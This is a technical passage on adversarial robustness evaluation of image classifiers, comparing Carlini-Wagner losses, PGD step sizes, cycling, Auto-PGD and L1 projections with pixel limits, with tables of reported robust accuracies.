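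To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps of binary search, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to the recent size of its gradient. This takes up to 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. Most of the iterations add little, since 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000. Plain gradient descent and descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but more slowly. The L2 attack can also start from several random points near the image, which lowers the risk of ending in a poor local minimum.

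A single value of c cannot replace the search. Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each MNIST image and found values from 2^−11 to 2^5, a 65,536-fold range. Adversarially trained models often needed a larger c than undefended ones. A possible reason is that, in the linear case, the smallest c that works is 2r/g, where r is the distance to the boundary and g is the length of the lead's gradient. This value rises as the boundary moves away and as the logits become less sensitive to the pixels.

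When the iteration budget is small, searching for c leaves fewer iterations for the optimisation. Rony and colleagues tuned the attack for 100 iterations on MNIST. When they targeted the hardest class for each image, the attack succeeded on 31.7% of images with one fixed c and on 69.9% with four values of c at 25 iterations each. In untargeted attacks, however, the median distance was larger with four values (1.74) than with one (1.64). The full setting of nine searches always succeeded.

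Some software leaves out the search for c. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, note that the attack is often much slower than others and that fixing c speeds it up. *Torchattacks* (2020), the report on another library, treats c as a setting for the user to choose. Fixing c may help explain why the L2 versions in different libraries perform so differently. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues scored the Torchattacks version at 65.3% and the best version at 96.0%. The fixed c is probably not the only cause, because the Torchattacks version also stopped after about 200 of the 1,000 iterations the benchmark allowed.

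### Seven losses compared

Many functions are zero or less exactly when the target class wins, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven of them. They tested each function with three ways of enforcing the pixel limits, on 1,000 MNIST cases, and searched for c every time. The table gives the mean L2 distance for randomly chosen target classes. Where an attack sometimes failed, the success rate is in brackets and the mean covers only the successes. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of max(z, 0).

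| Loss | tanh | Clipping inside the loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Softplus of that margin | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
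| Margin between logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Softplus of that margin | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin between logits as their loss. They say that the best and worst losses differ in quality by a factor of three, and they call cross-entropy the worst. The table supports only part of this. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its distances were 21% to 27% longer than those of the logit margin. The largest distances, and all the failures, came from the three losses based on differences in probability. Their low means in the first column are misleading, because the attacks succeeded on only about half of the cases, presumably the easier ones.

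Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the gradients of some losses grow enormously on the way to the boundary. They report that the gradient of cross-entropy averaged about 2^−20 at the clean image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. A two-class linear model reproduces these numbers. If the true class leads by m and the gradient of m has length 1, the cross-entropy gradient has length 1/(1 + exp(m)). This is 2^−20 at a lead of 13.9 and 2^−1 at the boundary, where m = 0.

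No single c suits both ends of such a path. A short step of length s adds s to the distance and lowers the loss term by at most c · s times the length of the gradient, so the attack leaves the clean image only if c exceeds 1 divided by that length. This threshold is about a million at the clean image but 2 at the boundary. A c large enough to start the attack is therefore some 500,000 times too large at the boundary, where the distance then has almost no effect on the search. The logit margin avoids this problem because, as Carlini and Wagner found, the target's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example. The gradient therefore stays about the same size, and one c works throughout.

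This account best fits the losses built on probabilities. A softmax probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the pixels change, so these losses have tiny gradients at a confidently classified image. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10^−10 to 10^10, the average c for the shortfall loss was 10^6.

Cross-entropy is less clear. The calculation above is for the true class, but a targeted attack would normally lower the cross-entropy of the target class, −log p_t. The gradient of that loss is close to full size at the clean image and shrinks as the target gains probability. The paper's formula for this loss has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, so it is uncertain which version was measured. The fifth loss in the table, also a logarithm of the target's probability, came within 3% of the logit margin, but its printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

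Rony and colleagues describe the same difficulty for attacks that add a loss to a distance. Cross-entropy starts very low, rises by several orders of magnitude during the attack and has no upper limit, so it can dominate the sum. DDN can use cross-entropy because it does not add the loss to a distance and, like PGD, discards the size of the gradient. The growth that makes cross-entropy unsuitable for the Carlini-Wagner objective therefore does not lengthen PGD's perturbations. However, a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero stops PGD too.

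### Keeping the pixels valid

The three columns of the table correspond to three ways of keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

**Projection** takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips each pixel to its valid range, as PGD does. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but unlike the PGD attack, it does not confine the example to a ball of radius ε. Clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as gradient descent with momentum, because that information does not account for the change clipping makes.

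**Clipping inside the loss** leaves the optimiser's variables unrestricted and replaces f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). Suppose a pixel starts at 0.95 and a step takes its variable to 1.3. The network receives 1, as it would if the variable were 1.2 or 1.4. Small changes to the variable of a saturated pixel like this one have no effect on f, so the partial derivative is zero. Even if a darker pixel would later help the attack, the gradient of f won't move the variable back down, and it can get stuck.

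**The tanh substitution** replaces the abrupt limit on pixel values with a gradual one. A pixel with value p changes with its variable w at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.095 at 0.95 and 0.002 at 0.999. The rate stays above zero for any finite w, so the gradient can still move the pixel away from the limit.

A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1, like the black background of an MNIST digit, would need an infinite w. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by stretching the range very slightly, and ART uses a factor of 0.999999 for the same purpose. With that factor, a black pixel starts at w = −7.25, where a small change in w changes the pixel by only about a millionth as much. Adam enlarges the step for variables with small gradients, but at a learning rate of 0.01 it would still need more than 500 steps to raise the pixel to 0.02. An attack with only 100 iterations may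 therefore barely change such pixels.

With enough iterations, the choice between tanh and projection made almost no difference. For the logit margin, the mean distances were 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with projection for random targets, 1.94 and 1.95 for the easiest target, and 6.03 and 5.89 for the hardest. Clipping inside the loss was 12% to 24% worse than tanh. Since PGD uses projection, this choice is unlikely to account for much of its gap to Carlini-Wagner. However, the evidence comes from very long runs on an undefended MNIST network, and their small steps differ from PGD's fixed steps.

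Real images also store each pixel value as one of 256 levels. The attack ignores this during the search and rounds at the end, which can undo a very small perturbation. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, the mean distance for random targets was 0.33. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, that changes each by about 1.5 levels, so rounding by up to half a level matters. When rounding made an adversarial example fail, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time by one level until the example fooled the network again, and this repair always succeeded.

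### The L∞ attack

Replacing the L2 norm with the L∞ norm in the objective works poorly, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change and its gradient therefore acts on only one pixel. For example, if two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, and raising either lowers f, the penalty reduces the first change while minimising f increases the second, giving something like 0.49 and 0.50. The next step does the reverse, so the attack oscillates between the two points without reducing the larger change. Progress is even slower when thousands of pixels are near the maximum.

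Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution in which every change is smaller than τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. Each search starts with a very small c, which is doubled until the attack succeeds. It takes 33 reductions to bring τ from 1 to below 8/255. Because each threshold is 10% lower than the last, even a perfect optimiser could return a distance up to 11% above the minimum.

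Each round of this procedure resembles an attack with a fixed budget τ, except that the attack can temporarily leave the ball and is penalised for doing so. This makes the L∞ version closer than the L2 version to PGD with a shrinking ε. Carlini and Wagner describe the L∞ version's results as comparable in quality to those of earlier attacks.

It is also hard to run well. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) tested only 100 images per dataset because the attack takes so much computation, and on MNIST it replaced the two adaptive searches with a grid of 8 values of c and 30 of τ. A good starting learning rate, 0.01/c, was critical to finding any adversarial examples. Cinà and colleagues limited attacks to 2,000 passes per image, and under that limit two libraries' L∞ versions of Carlini-Wagner were among the five weakest L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.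 One of them fooled a network on every image but scored only 0.6%, because the examples it found were so far from the original images.

### What "CW" means in a table of results

Many papers report an accuracy "under CW" at a fixed L∞ budget, often with a number of steps such as 30 or 40. This attack is usually PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. It has no distance term and no search over c, so it doesn't try to shorten the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues state that their "CW" is this combination, and *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) takes it from the code of two earlier papers. ART's "Carlini & Wagner L∞ attack" also minimises the margin loss within a fixed ε, but uses a tanh substitution to keep each pixel inside both the ball and the pixel limits. The ART report warns that this is not the original procedure.

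Results labelled "Carlini-Wagner" can look comparable when they are not. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, reported "Carlini-Wagner" accuracies of 46.8% and 57.1% come from different attacks under different norms. Mądry and colleagues got 46.8% from 30 steps of PGD with the margin loss at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Rony and colleagues got 57.1% by running the original L2 attack and counting the images for which it found no adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.5. A reader can usually tell the attacks apart by their settings. The original has a number of search steps for c and produces a distance for each image, while the PGD variant needs a value of ε in advance.

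The margin loss does not always make PGD stronger, either. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at ε = 0.3 and 40 steps, PGD was slightly weaker with the margin loss, which left 94.0% accuracy, than with cross-entropy, which left 93.2%. Raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy with the margin loss only to 93.9%. On CIFAR-10, PGD left 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps with the margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

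Results on a wider range of models favour the margin loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum on 43 models defended in L∞. The average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. For models defended in L2, the choice of loss made little difference. Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against PGD with cross-entropy, which may have made them especially resistant to that attack. Consistent with this, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* reports that as the budget used in adversarial training grew, accuracy under ordinary PGD rose while accuracy under PGD with the margin loss fell.

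## Step size, number of steps and pixel limits

Whichever loss PGD uses, the evaluator fixes the length and number of its steps in advance. If the steps are too short or too few, PGD can't reach part of the ball. If they are too long, it can jump over an adversarial example. A step also loses part of its effect when it pushes a pixel that is already at 0 or 1 out of that range. In each case, PGD can fail at a budget where an adversarial example exists, so the smallest budget at which it succeeds can overestimate the distance to the nearest one.

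### How far the steps can reach

After T steps of length α, the image is at most T·α from its starting point, because projection and clipping never lengthen a step in L2 or L∞. To get from the clean image to the edge of the ball, PGD therefore needs

T · α ≥ ε

An evaluator who sets ε = 0.3 but runs ten steps of 0.01 from the clean image tests only perturbations up to 0.1. In the linear example, the true class leads by 1 − 3δ_1 − 4δ_2 and the minimal L∞ distance is 0.143. The attack ends at (0.1, 0.1), where the true class still leads by 0.3, so the evaluator records the image as robust at 0.3. Five more steps would take PGD to (0.15, 0.15) and change the label. Searching over ε doesn't help if the step size and number of steps stay the same, because every ε above 0.1 gives the same result.

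With a random start, the steps may have to cover more ground. A pixel that starts at −ε may need to end at +ε, a distance of 2ε. The last column below gives the share of pixels that can reach the better end of their range, assuming that their gradients never change sign and ignoring the pixel limits:

| Setting | ε | Steps | Total path | Pixels that can reach the better end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
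| Example above | 0.3 | 10 of 0.01 | 0.33ε | 17% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 1.33ε | 67% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 | 1.75ε | 88% |
| Durgule | 0.1 or 0.2 | 20 of ε/4 | 5ε | 100% |

With both of Mądry and colleagues' settings, PGD can move far enough to reach any point in the allowed region from the clean image, but not from every random start. This may partly explain why more steps and restarts lowered the robust accuracy they measured on MNIST.

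The condition is only a minimum, because it assumes that every step goes the same way. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) compares step sizes on cybersecurity classifiers that take tabular data. With a step size of 0.01, which is the largest budget divided by the number of steps, PGD was weaker than the one-step FGSM. PGD grew stronger with larger steps and beat FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper nevertheless recommends dividing each budget by the number of steps, which gives exactly the minimum step size. If a pixel starts at its clean value and moves the wrong way once in ten such steps, it ends at 0.8ε, whereas FGSM moves it by the full ε.

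Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran into the same problem when they attacked networks at many budgets. With some standard step sizes, the perturbations never reached length ε, and the effective budget was well below the nominal one. To choose a better length, they treated the steps as a random walk. In L2, T steps in unrelated directions take the image about α√T from its start, rather than αT. Setting this distance equal to ε gives

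α = ε / √T

and they doubled the result to be safe. For 40 steps, the doubled length is 0.32ε, about 13 times the 0.025ε that would be enough on a straight path.

In L∞, only the pixel that has moved furthest has to reach ε, so the formula also depends on the number of pixels d:

α = ε / (√T · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d))

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d. It is 3.0 for an MNIST image and 4.4 for an ImageNet image. With doubling, the formula gives a step of 0.031 for the MNIST setting in the table, three times the length that Mądry and colleagues used. For their CIFAR-10 setting it gives 1.8/255, slightly less than theirs. Godfrey and colleagues call the random-walk assumption almost certainly false. Successive gradients usually agree to some extent, so the formula tends to give steps that are too long.

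An attack can have far too few steps even when their total length is nearly ε. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original evaluation of a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. That evaluation used ten steps of 0.003 at ε = 0.031, for a total length of 97% of ε, and robust accuracy on 100 images was 48%. With 100 steps, it was 0%.

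They also propose a test for unfinished attacks, which flags an image if at least 1% of the total improvement in its best loss came in the last ten steps. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so the test flags every image on which the loss improved at all.

On other networks, PGD finds most of the adversarial examples it will find within a few steps. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a seven-step PGD attack with a tuned step length on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was 65.5% after one step, 46.7% after three, 43.8% after five and 43.2% after seven. Seven steps are nearly enough on this network, but ten are useless on another, so an evaluator has to check convergence on each model separately.

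### Steps that jump over an adversarial example

Suppose an image has one adjustable pixel and the model misclassifies it only when the pixel changes by 0.105 to 0.108, inclusive. The loss rises up to a change of 0.1065 and falls beyond it. PGD starts at the clean image with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.01. After ten steps it is at 0.10, where the gradient is still positive, so it moves to 0.11. The gradient there is negative, so it moves back to 0.10. It keeps alternating between these two points and never lands in the misclassified interval, however many steps it takes. With α = 0.005, it reaches 0.105 at step 21.

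This happens because PGD discards the size of the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slope flattens, but a sign step keeps its full length up to the peak, so PGD can step over an interval narrower than α. A random start shifts all the points. In this example, each start has a 30% chance of hitting the interval, because the interval's width (0.003) is 30% of the step size (0.01). Five random starts would find it 83% of the time.

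Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 in a single step moves the image an L2 distance of 0.43, close to the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Shorter steps make PGD more precise, but they also reduce how far it can move unless the evaluator adds more steps.

### Cycles and what extra iterations add

If PGD with a fixed step returns to a point it has already visited, it computes the same gradient, takes the same step and repeats the same loop for ever, provided the model is not random. Doldo and colleagues use this to save computation. Their version of PGD stores a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs. It gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, because the skipped steps could not have changed the outcome.

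They tested it on 12 defended networks with a limit of 1,000 steps per image and α = ε/4. It saved about 90% of the iterations on four of the five ImageNet networks and 42% on the fifth. On the three CIFAR-10 networks it saved 46%, 95% and 96%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it saved about 96% on two networks but less than 2% on the other two. On those two, the typical run on a surviving image used all 1,000 steps without repeating a point.

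Extra iterations add very little either way. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the seven CIFAR networks. In the last column, the attack jumps to a new random point whenever it detects a cycle:

| Network | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 500 steps with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 45.02 | 44.93 | 45.03 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93 | 38.93 | 38.68 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19 | 48.19 | 47.85 |
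| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.30 | 40.22 | 40.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 62.02 | 62.01 | 61.92 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05 | 59.05 | 58.78 |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 59.61 | 59.61 | 59.34 |

Doubling the number of steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points, and the jumps lowered it by at most 0.34 points. On most networks, successful PGD attacks took a median of two or three steps.

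The surviving images may still have adversarial examples within the budget. The published AutoAttack scores for these networks differ from the PGD scores by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100, so other attacks break some of the images that PGD leaves. A cycle proves only that PGD will never succeed with that step length from that starting point. The one-pixel attack above also cycles between two points, even though an adversarial example lies between them. If most runs end in cycles, the evaluator should change the step length or the loss instead of adding iterations.

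The one-pixel example cycles in the interior of the L∞ ball, but Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary. However, an image is on the boundary as soon as one pixel has changed by ε, and its other pixels can still be jumping back and forth inside their ranges. In the seven-step attack that Yang and colleagues tracked, 86.9% of the pixels ended at the limit, so about 400 of the 3,072 could still jump this way.

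### How Auto-PGD sets its own step

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD in 2020 so that the evaluator sets only ε and the number of steps, not the step length. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes an exploration phase that ranges over the whole ball, followed by an exploitation phase with smaller, more frequent improvements. The initial step length is 2ε, the full width of the ball, so a single step can reach any part of it.

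Auto-PGD also adds momentum. At each iteration, it computes an ordinary PGD step, which leads to a point z, and combines it with the previous move:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + 0.75 · (z − x_t) + 0.25 · (x_t − x_{t−1}) )

where Π projects onto the valid part of the ball. Momentum damps the back-and-forth movement, because two opposite moves partly cancel.

At set checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either

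- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far. On the one-pixel example with ε = 0.15, a run of 100 steps goes as follows if we ignore momentum:

| Steps | Step length | Points visited in turn | Best point so far |
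|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 0.3 | 0.15, −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 23–41 | 0.15 | 0, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 42–57 | 0.075 | 0.075, 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 58–70 | 0.0375 | 0.1125, 0.075 | 0.1125 |
| 71–80 | 0.0188 | 0.0938, 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| 81–87 | 0.0094 | 0.1031, 0.1125 | 0.1031 |
| 88–93 | 0.0047 | 0.1078, 0.1031 | 0.1078 |

Every stage cycles, but each halving brings the two points closer together, and at step 88 the attack lands in the adversarial interval.

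Croce and Hein concluded that Auto-PGD was stronger than PGD with a fixed step, and thought this was because it avoids cycles. They gave PGD five random starts of 100 steps each. Doldo and colleagues object that PGD would do better if it moved on to a new start as soon as it entered a cycle. They compared Auto-PGD, using cross-entropy, with 500 steps of fixed-step PGD on the seven CIFAR networks in the table above. On three networks, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than 1.3 points. On the other four, it was 7 to 11 points higher under Auto-PGD, which would make Auto-PGD a much weaker attack than PGD.

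At least one of these four results looks wrong. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% for the Carmon2019 network under Auto-PGD. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues measured 59% with the same attack and loss on 100 images, and Croce and Hein had reported 60.64% with a different loss. A sample of 100 is small, but the two lower figures are close, and Doldo and colleagues found that the choice between these losses made little difference. The high figure, and perhaps the other three results, may come from how they ran Auto-PGD.

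On the three remaining networks, a well-chosen fixed step did about as well as the adaptive one. But Croce and Hein's tests of different step lengths informed the choice of ε/4, and Doldo and colleagues note that it is not the best length for every network. Auto-PGD is most useful when nobody has tuned the step. Without any tuning, it reduced accuracy to 0% on the ensemble defence that had kept 48% accuracy against ten short steps.

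### Returning the last point instead of the best

An attack can also find an adversarial example and then move off it. In the one-pixel example with α = 0.005, PGD reaches an adversarial example at 0.105 on step 21, moves to a correctly classified point at 0.11 on step 22, and then keeps alternating between the two. If the evaluator runs 100 steps and checks only the final point, the attack counts as a failure, even though it reached an adversarial example 40 times.

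Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most-used attack libraries. All four returned the last point even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. The effect depends on the model. It did not appear in their tests of an undefended network or an ordinary adversarially trained one, where the attack converged smoothly.

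When PGD attacked k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, it found an adversarial example but returned a correctly classified point on 23% of the images. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and an attack can easily step off an adversarial example. If the 23% refers to all 100 test images, keeping the adversarial examples PGD had found would have lowered the measured robust accuracy from 67% to 44%. When the attack also smoothed the gradient and ran for more iterations, the measured accuracy fell to 9%.

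The same fault affected 33% of images for a defence that randomly transforms its input. The original evaluation gave this defence a robust accuracy of only 32%. Some of the lost successes may have been due to chance, because a randomised model can mislabel an image once and label it correctly the next time.

*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, compares two versions of PGD on k-winners-take-all. Robust accuracy was 100% under Foolbox's PGD and 60% under a version that keeps the best point. The test used only five images, so the difference is two images, and the two programs may differ in other ways.

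The "best" point should be a misclassified one, not merely the one with the highest loss. A correctly classified point can have a higher loss than an adversarial one, as the three-class example in the section on PGD's fixed radius showed. The attack should therefore check the predicted label after every step and save any misclassified point.

### Pixels that are already at 0 or 1

A pixel at 1 cannot become brighter, so clipping cancels any step that would raise it. Suppose an image has two pixels, the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, and after changes δ_1 and δ_2 the true class leads by 1.92 − 3δ_1 − 4δ_2. The lead falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), so with an L2 budget of 0.5, a step that uses the whole budget would be (0.3, 0.4). Clipping reduces it to (0, 0.4), which leaves a fifth of the budget unused and cuts the lead by 1.6, too little to change the label. The perturbation (0,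 0.5) satisfies both the pixel limits and the budget, and it would change the label by cutting the lead by 2.

More steps recover part of the lost change to the second pixel. If PGD repeats the full step of 0.5, that change grows from 0.4 to 0.468 and then settles at 0.473. The label flips only at 0.48, so the attack fails even though the budget is large enough to flip it. With a smaller step of α = 0.125, the second pixel's change reaches 0.4945 at the fifth step, and the attack succeeds. PGD still wastes part of each step on the first pixel, but that part is now small compared with the change it has already built up.

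A single L2 step loses more of its length to clipping when more pixels are already at a limit of the valid range. If all gradient entries are equally large and half of those at such pixels point out of the range, the step loses 23% of its length when 80% of the image's pixels are at a limit, and 2.5% when 10% are. The loss should therefore be greatest on datasets like MNIST, whose images have black backgrounds, and small on ordinary photographs. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by only 0.009 when spread evenly, so few pixels reach a limit during the attack unless they start near one.

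In L∞, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. If clipping prevents a pixel from using its full allowance, the other pixels could not have used the remainder anyway. The pixel limits therefore shrink the set of valid perturbations, but they do not stop PGD from using the whole set.

Clipping to the ε-ball could still harm the search by discarding information between steps. Yang and colleagues tested this in L∞ with an attack that uses raw gradients rather than their signs. It keeps an unclipped copy of the perturbation and clips only the copy given to the network. On their CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy after seven steps was 42.9% under this attack, 44.5% under raw gradients with ordinary clipping, and 43.2% under standard PGD. Ordinary clipping therefore weakened the raw-gradient attack, but the modified attack lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points more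 than standard PGD did.

### Projecting onto the ball and the pixel limits together

In L1 and L2, the pixels share one budget, so the order of projection and clipping matters. When PGD projects onto the ball first, a saturated pixel uses part of the budget, which clipping then discards. In the L2 example above, the second full step leads to (0.3, 0.8). Scaling this to length 0.5 gives (0.18, 0.47), and clipping leaves (0, 0.47). The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0, 0.5).

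Much more of the budget can be lost in L1. Suppose that one pixel can rise by at most 0.1 and another by 0.5, the budget is 0.3, and a step has led to changes of (0.5, 0.3). Projection onto an L1 ball subtracts the same amount from every change, setting any that would fall below zero to zero, until the total fits the budget. Here it subtracts 0.25 and gives (0.25, 0.05), which clipping reduces to (0.1, 0.05), only half of the budget. The exact projection accounts for the pixel limits while choosing how much to subtract. It subtracts only 0.1 and caps the first change at 0.1, giving (0.1, 0.2), which uses the full budget.

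An exact projection takes hardly any more computation. Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010), in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, had already published an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of variables. The L1 versions of PGD that came before *Mind the Box* nevertheless projected and then clipped. Croce and Hein compared the two methods by simulating PGD steps on random images. The points stayed on the surface of the L1 ball with the exact projection, but fell far into its interior with separate clipping when a step changed fewer than about 50 pixels. SLIDE, an established L1 attack with fixed steps, changes 31 at a time on CIFAR-10.

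Pixel limits also change which step is best. Without them, the best L1 step at the usual budget of 12 would change a single pixel by 12 times its range. With them, the best step moves the pixel with the largest gradient entry as far as it can go, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculated that for an image with uniformly random pixel values, this step changes about 25 pixels on average. Nearly all of them end at 0 or 1, so in L1 the pixel limits matter even for an image that starts with no saturated pixels.

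### Auto-PGD for L1

Croce and Hein combined the exact projection with a version of Auto-PGD for L1, which adjusts both the number of pixels changed in each step and the step length. Steps of 25 pixels would make slow progress, so the attack begins by changing a fifth of all pixels, with a step length of ε. After every 4% of the run, it sets the number of pixels for the next steps to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. If this number has not fallen by more than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it returns to the full step length and restarts from the best point.

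The attack also begins in a larger ball. It spends 30% of its steps at a budget of 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, and projects its result onto the smaller ball each time the budget shrinks. The best points in the ε-ball tend to lie on its sharp edges, which are much easier to reach from a larger ball than from inside.

Croce and Hein compared the attack with SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps and 1,000 images. These are some of the robust accuracies at ε = 12, in per cent:

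| Network | SLIDE | L1 Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for L1 by Croce and Hein | 66.6 | 61.3 |
| Trained for L1, L2 and L∞ by Maini and colleagues (MSD) | 53.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained for L2 (Augustin et al.) | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Trained for L∞ (Carmon et al.) | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 33.3 | 41.4 |

L1 Auto-PGD was stronger on 11 of the 12 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. The exception was k-winners-take-all, whose erratic loss makes gradient attacks unreliable in general. Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient, reduced that network's accuracy to 20.2%.

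Most of this advantage probably comes from the step rule. When Croce and Hein put the exact projection into SLIDE and changed nothing else, SLIDE improved only slightly, while their own attack improved much more with the same change. They found a similar advantage over earlier attacks when they tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so it is not limited to small images.

A weak L1 attack also makes adversarial training less effective. Several groups had found that training with ordinary L1 PGD produced networks with little real robustness. Croce and Hein instead used ten steps of L1 Auto-PGD in training, and their network had 60.3% robust accuracy under their L1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network.

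An attack can succeed much less often if it applies a limit only after the search. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any single pixel, on top of the L1 budget and the pixel limits. They either clipped the finished perturbation to the cap or projected onto all the limits at every step. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, the success rate of L1 Auto-PGD was 47% with clipping at the end and 92% with projection at every step. For the L1 version of FMN, the rates were 4% and 92%. Clipping probably reduces FMN's success rate more because FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that works and stops just past the decision boundary, so almost any trimming moves the image back across it.

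These figures don't measure how much ordinary pixel limits weaken PGD, because the cap is far tighter than those limits on most pixels, and PGD clips after every step, so later steps can make up for some of the loss. The experiment does show that the attacks could spread their changes over more pixels when the cap was applied during the attack. Across 18 combinations of attack, undefended network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

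In some cases, the attack succeeded more often with the cap. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, L1 Auto-PGD with a budget of 20 fooled the network on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack missed adversarial examples on at least 15% of the images. Running the attack more times narrows such gaps. On a ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues measured success rates of 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255 after one run, and 92.4% and 94.4% after five. Even with an adaptive step size, an attack that runs for 100 iterations from one start can therefore clearly overestimate L1 robustness on ImageNet.

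## When the gradient vanishes

The failures in the last section mostly came from how PGD uses the gradient. PGD can also fail because the gradient is zero, or too small for the computer to store, even though an adversarial example lies within the budget. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients fail to point to adversarial examples that exist. The gradient can vanish at the softmax, which saturates when one logit is far above the others, and a different loss fixes this. It can also vanish at hidden units, which saturate when changing their input doesn't change their output, and this can stop Carlini-Wagner as well as PGD.

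### How the softmax loses the gradient

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for the true class y is

L = −Z_y + log Σ_j exp(Z_j)

and its derivatives are

∂L/∂Z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂Z_i = p_i for every other class i.

Backpropagation multiplies each of these by the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels and adds up the results. Since 1 − p_y is the sum of the other probabilities, the total is

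∇_x L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇_x(Z_i − Z_y)

Each rival class contributes to the gradient the direction that closes the gap between its logit and the true class's, weighted by the rival's probability. When the model is very confident in the true class, all these weights are tiny. With two classes and a logit gap of m, the only weight is 1/(1 + exp(m)), which shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for every 10 added to a large gap.

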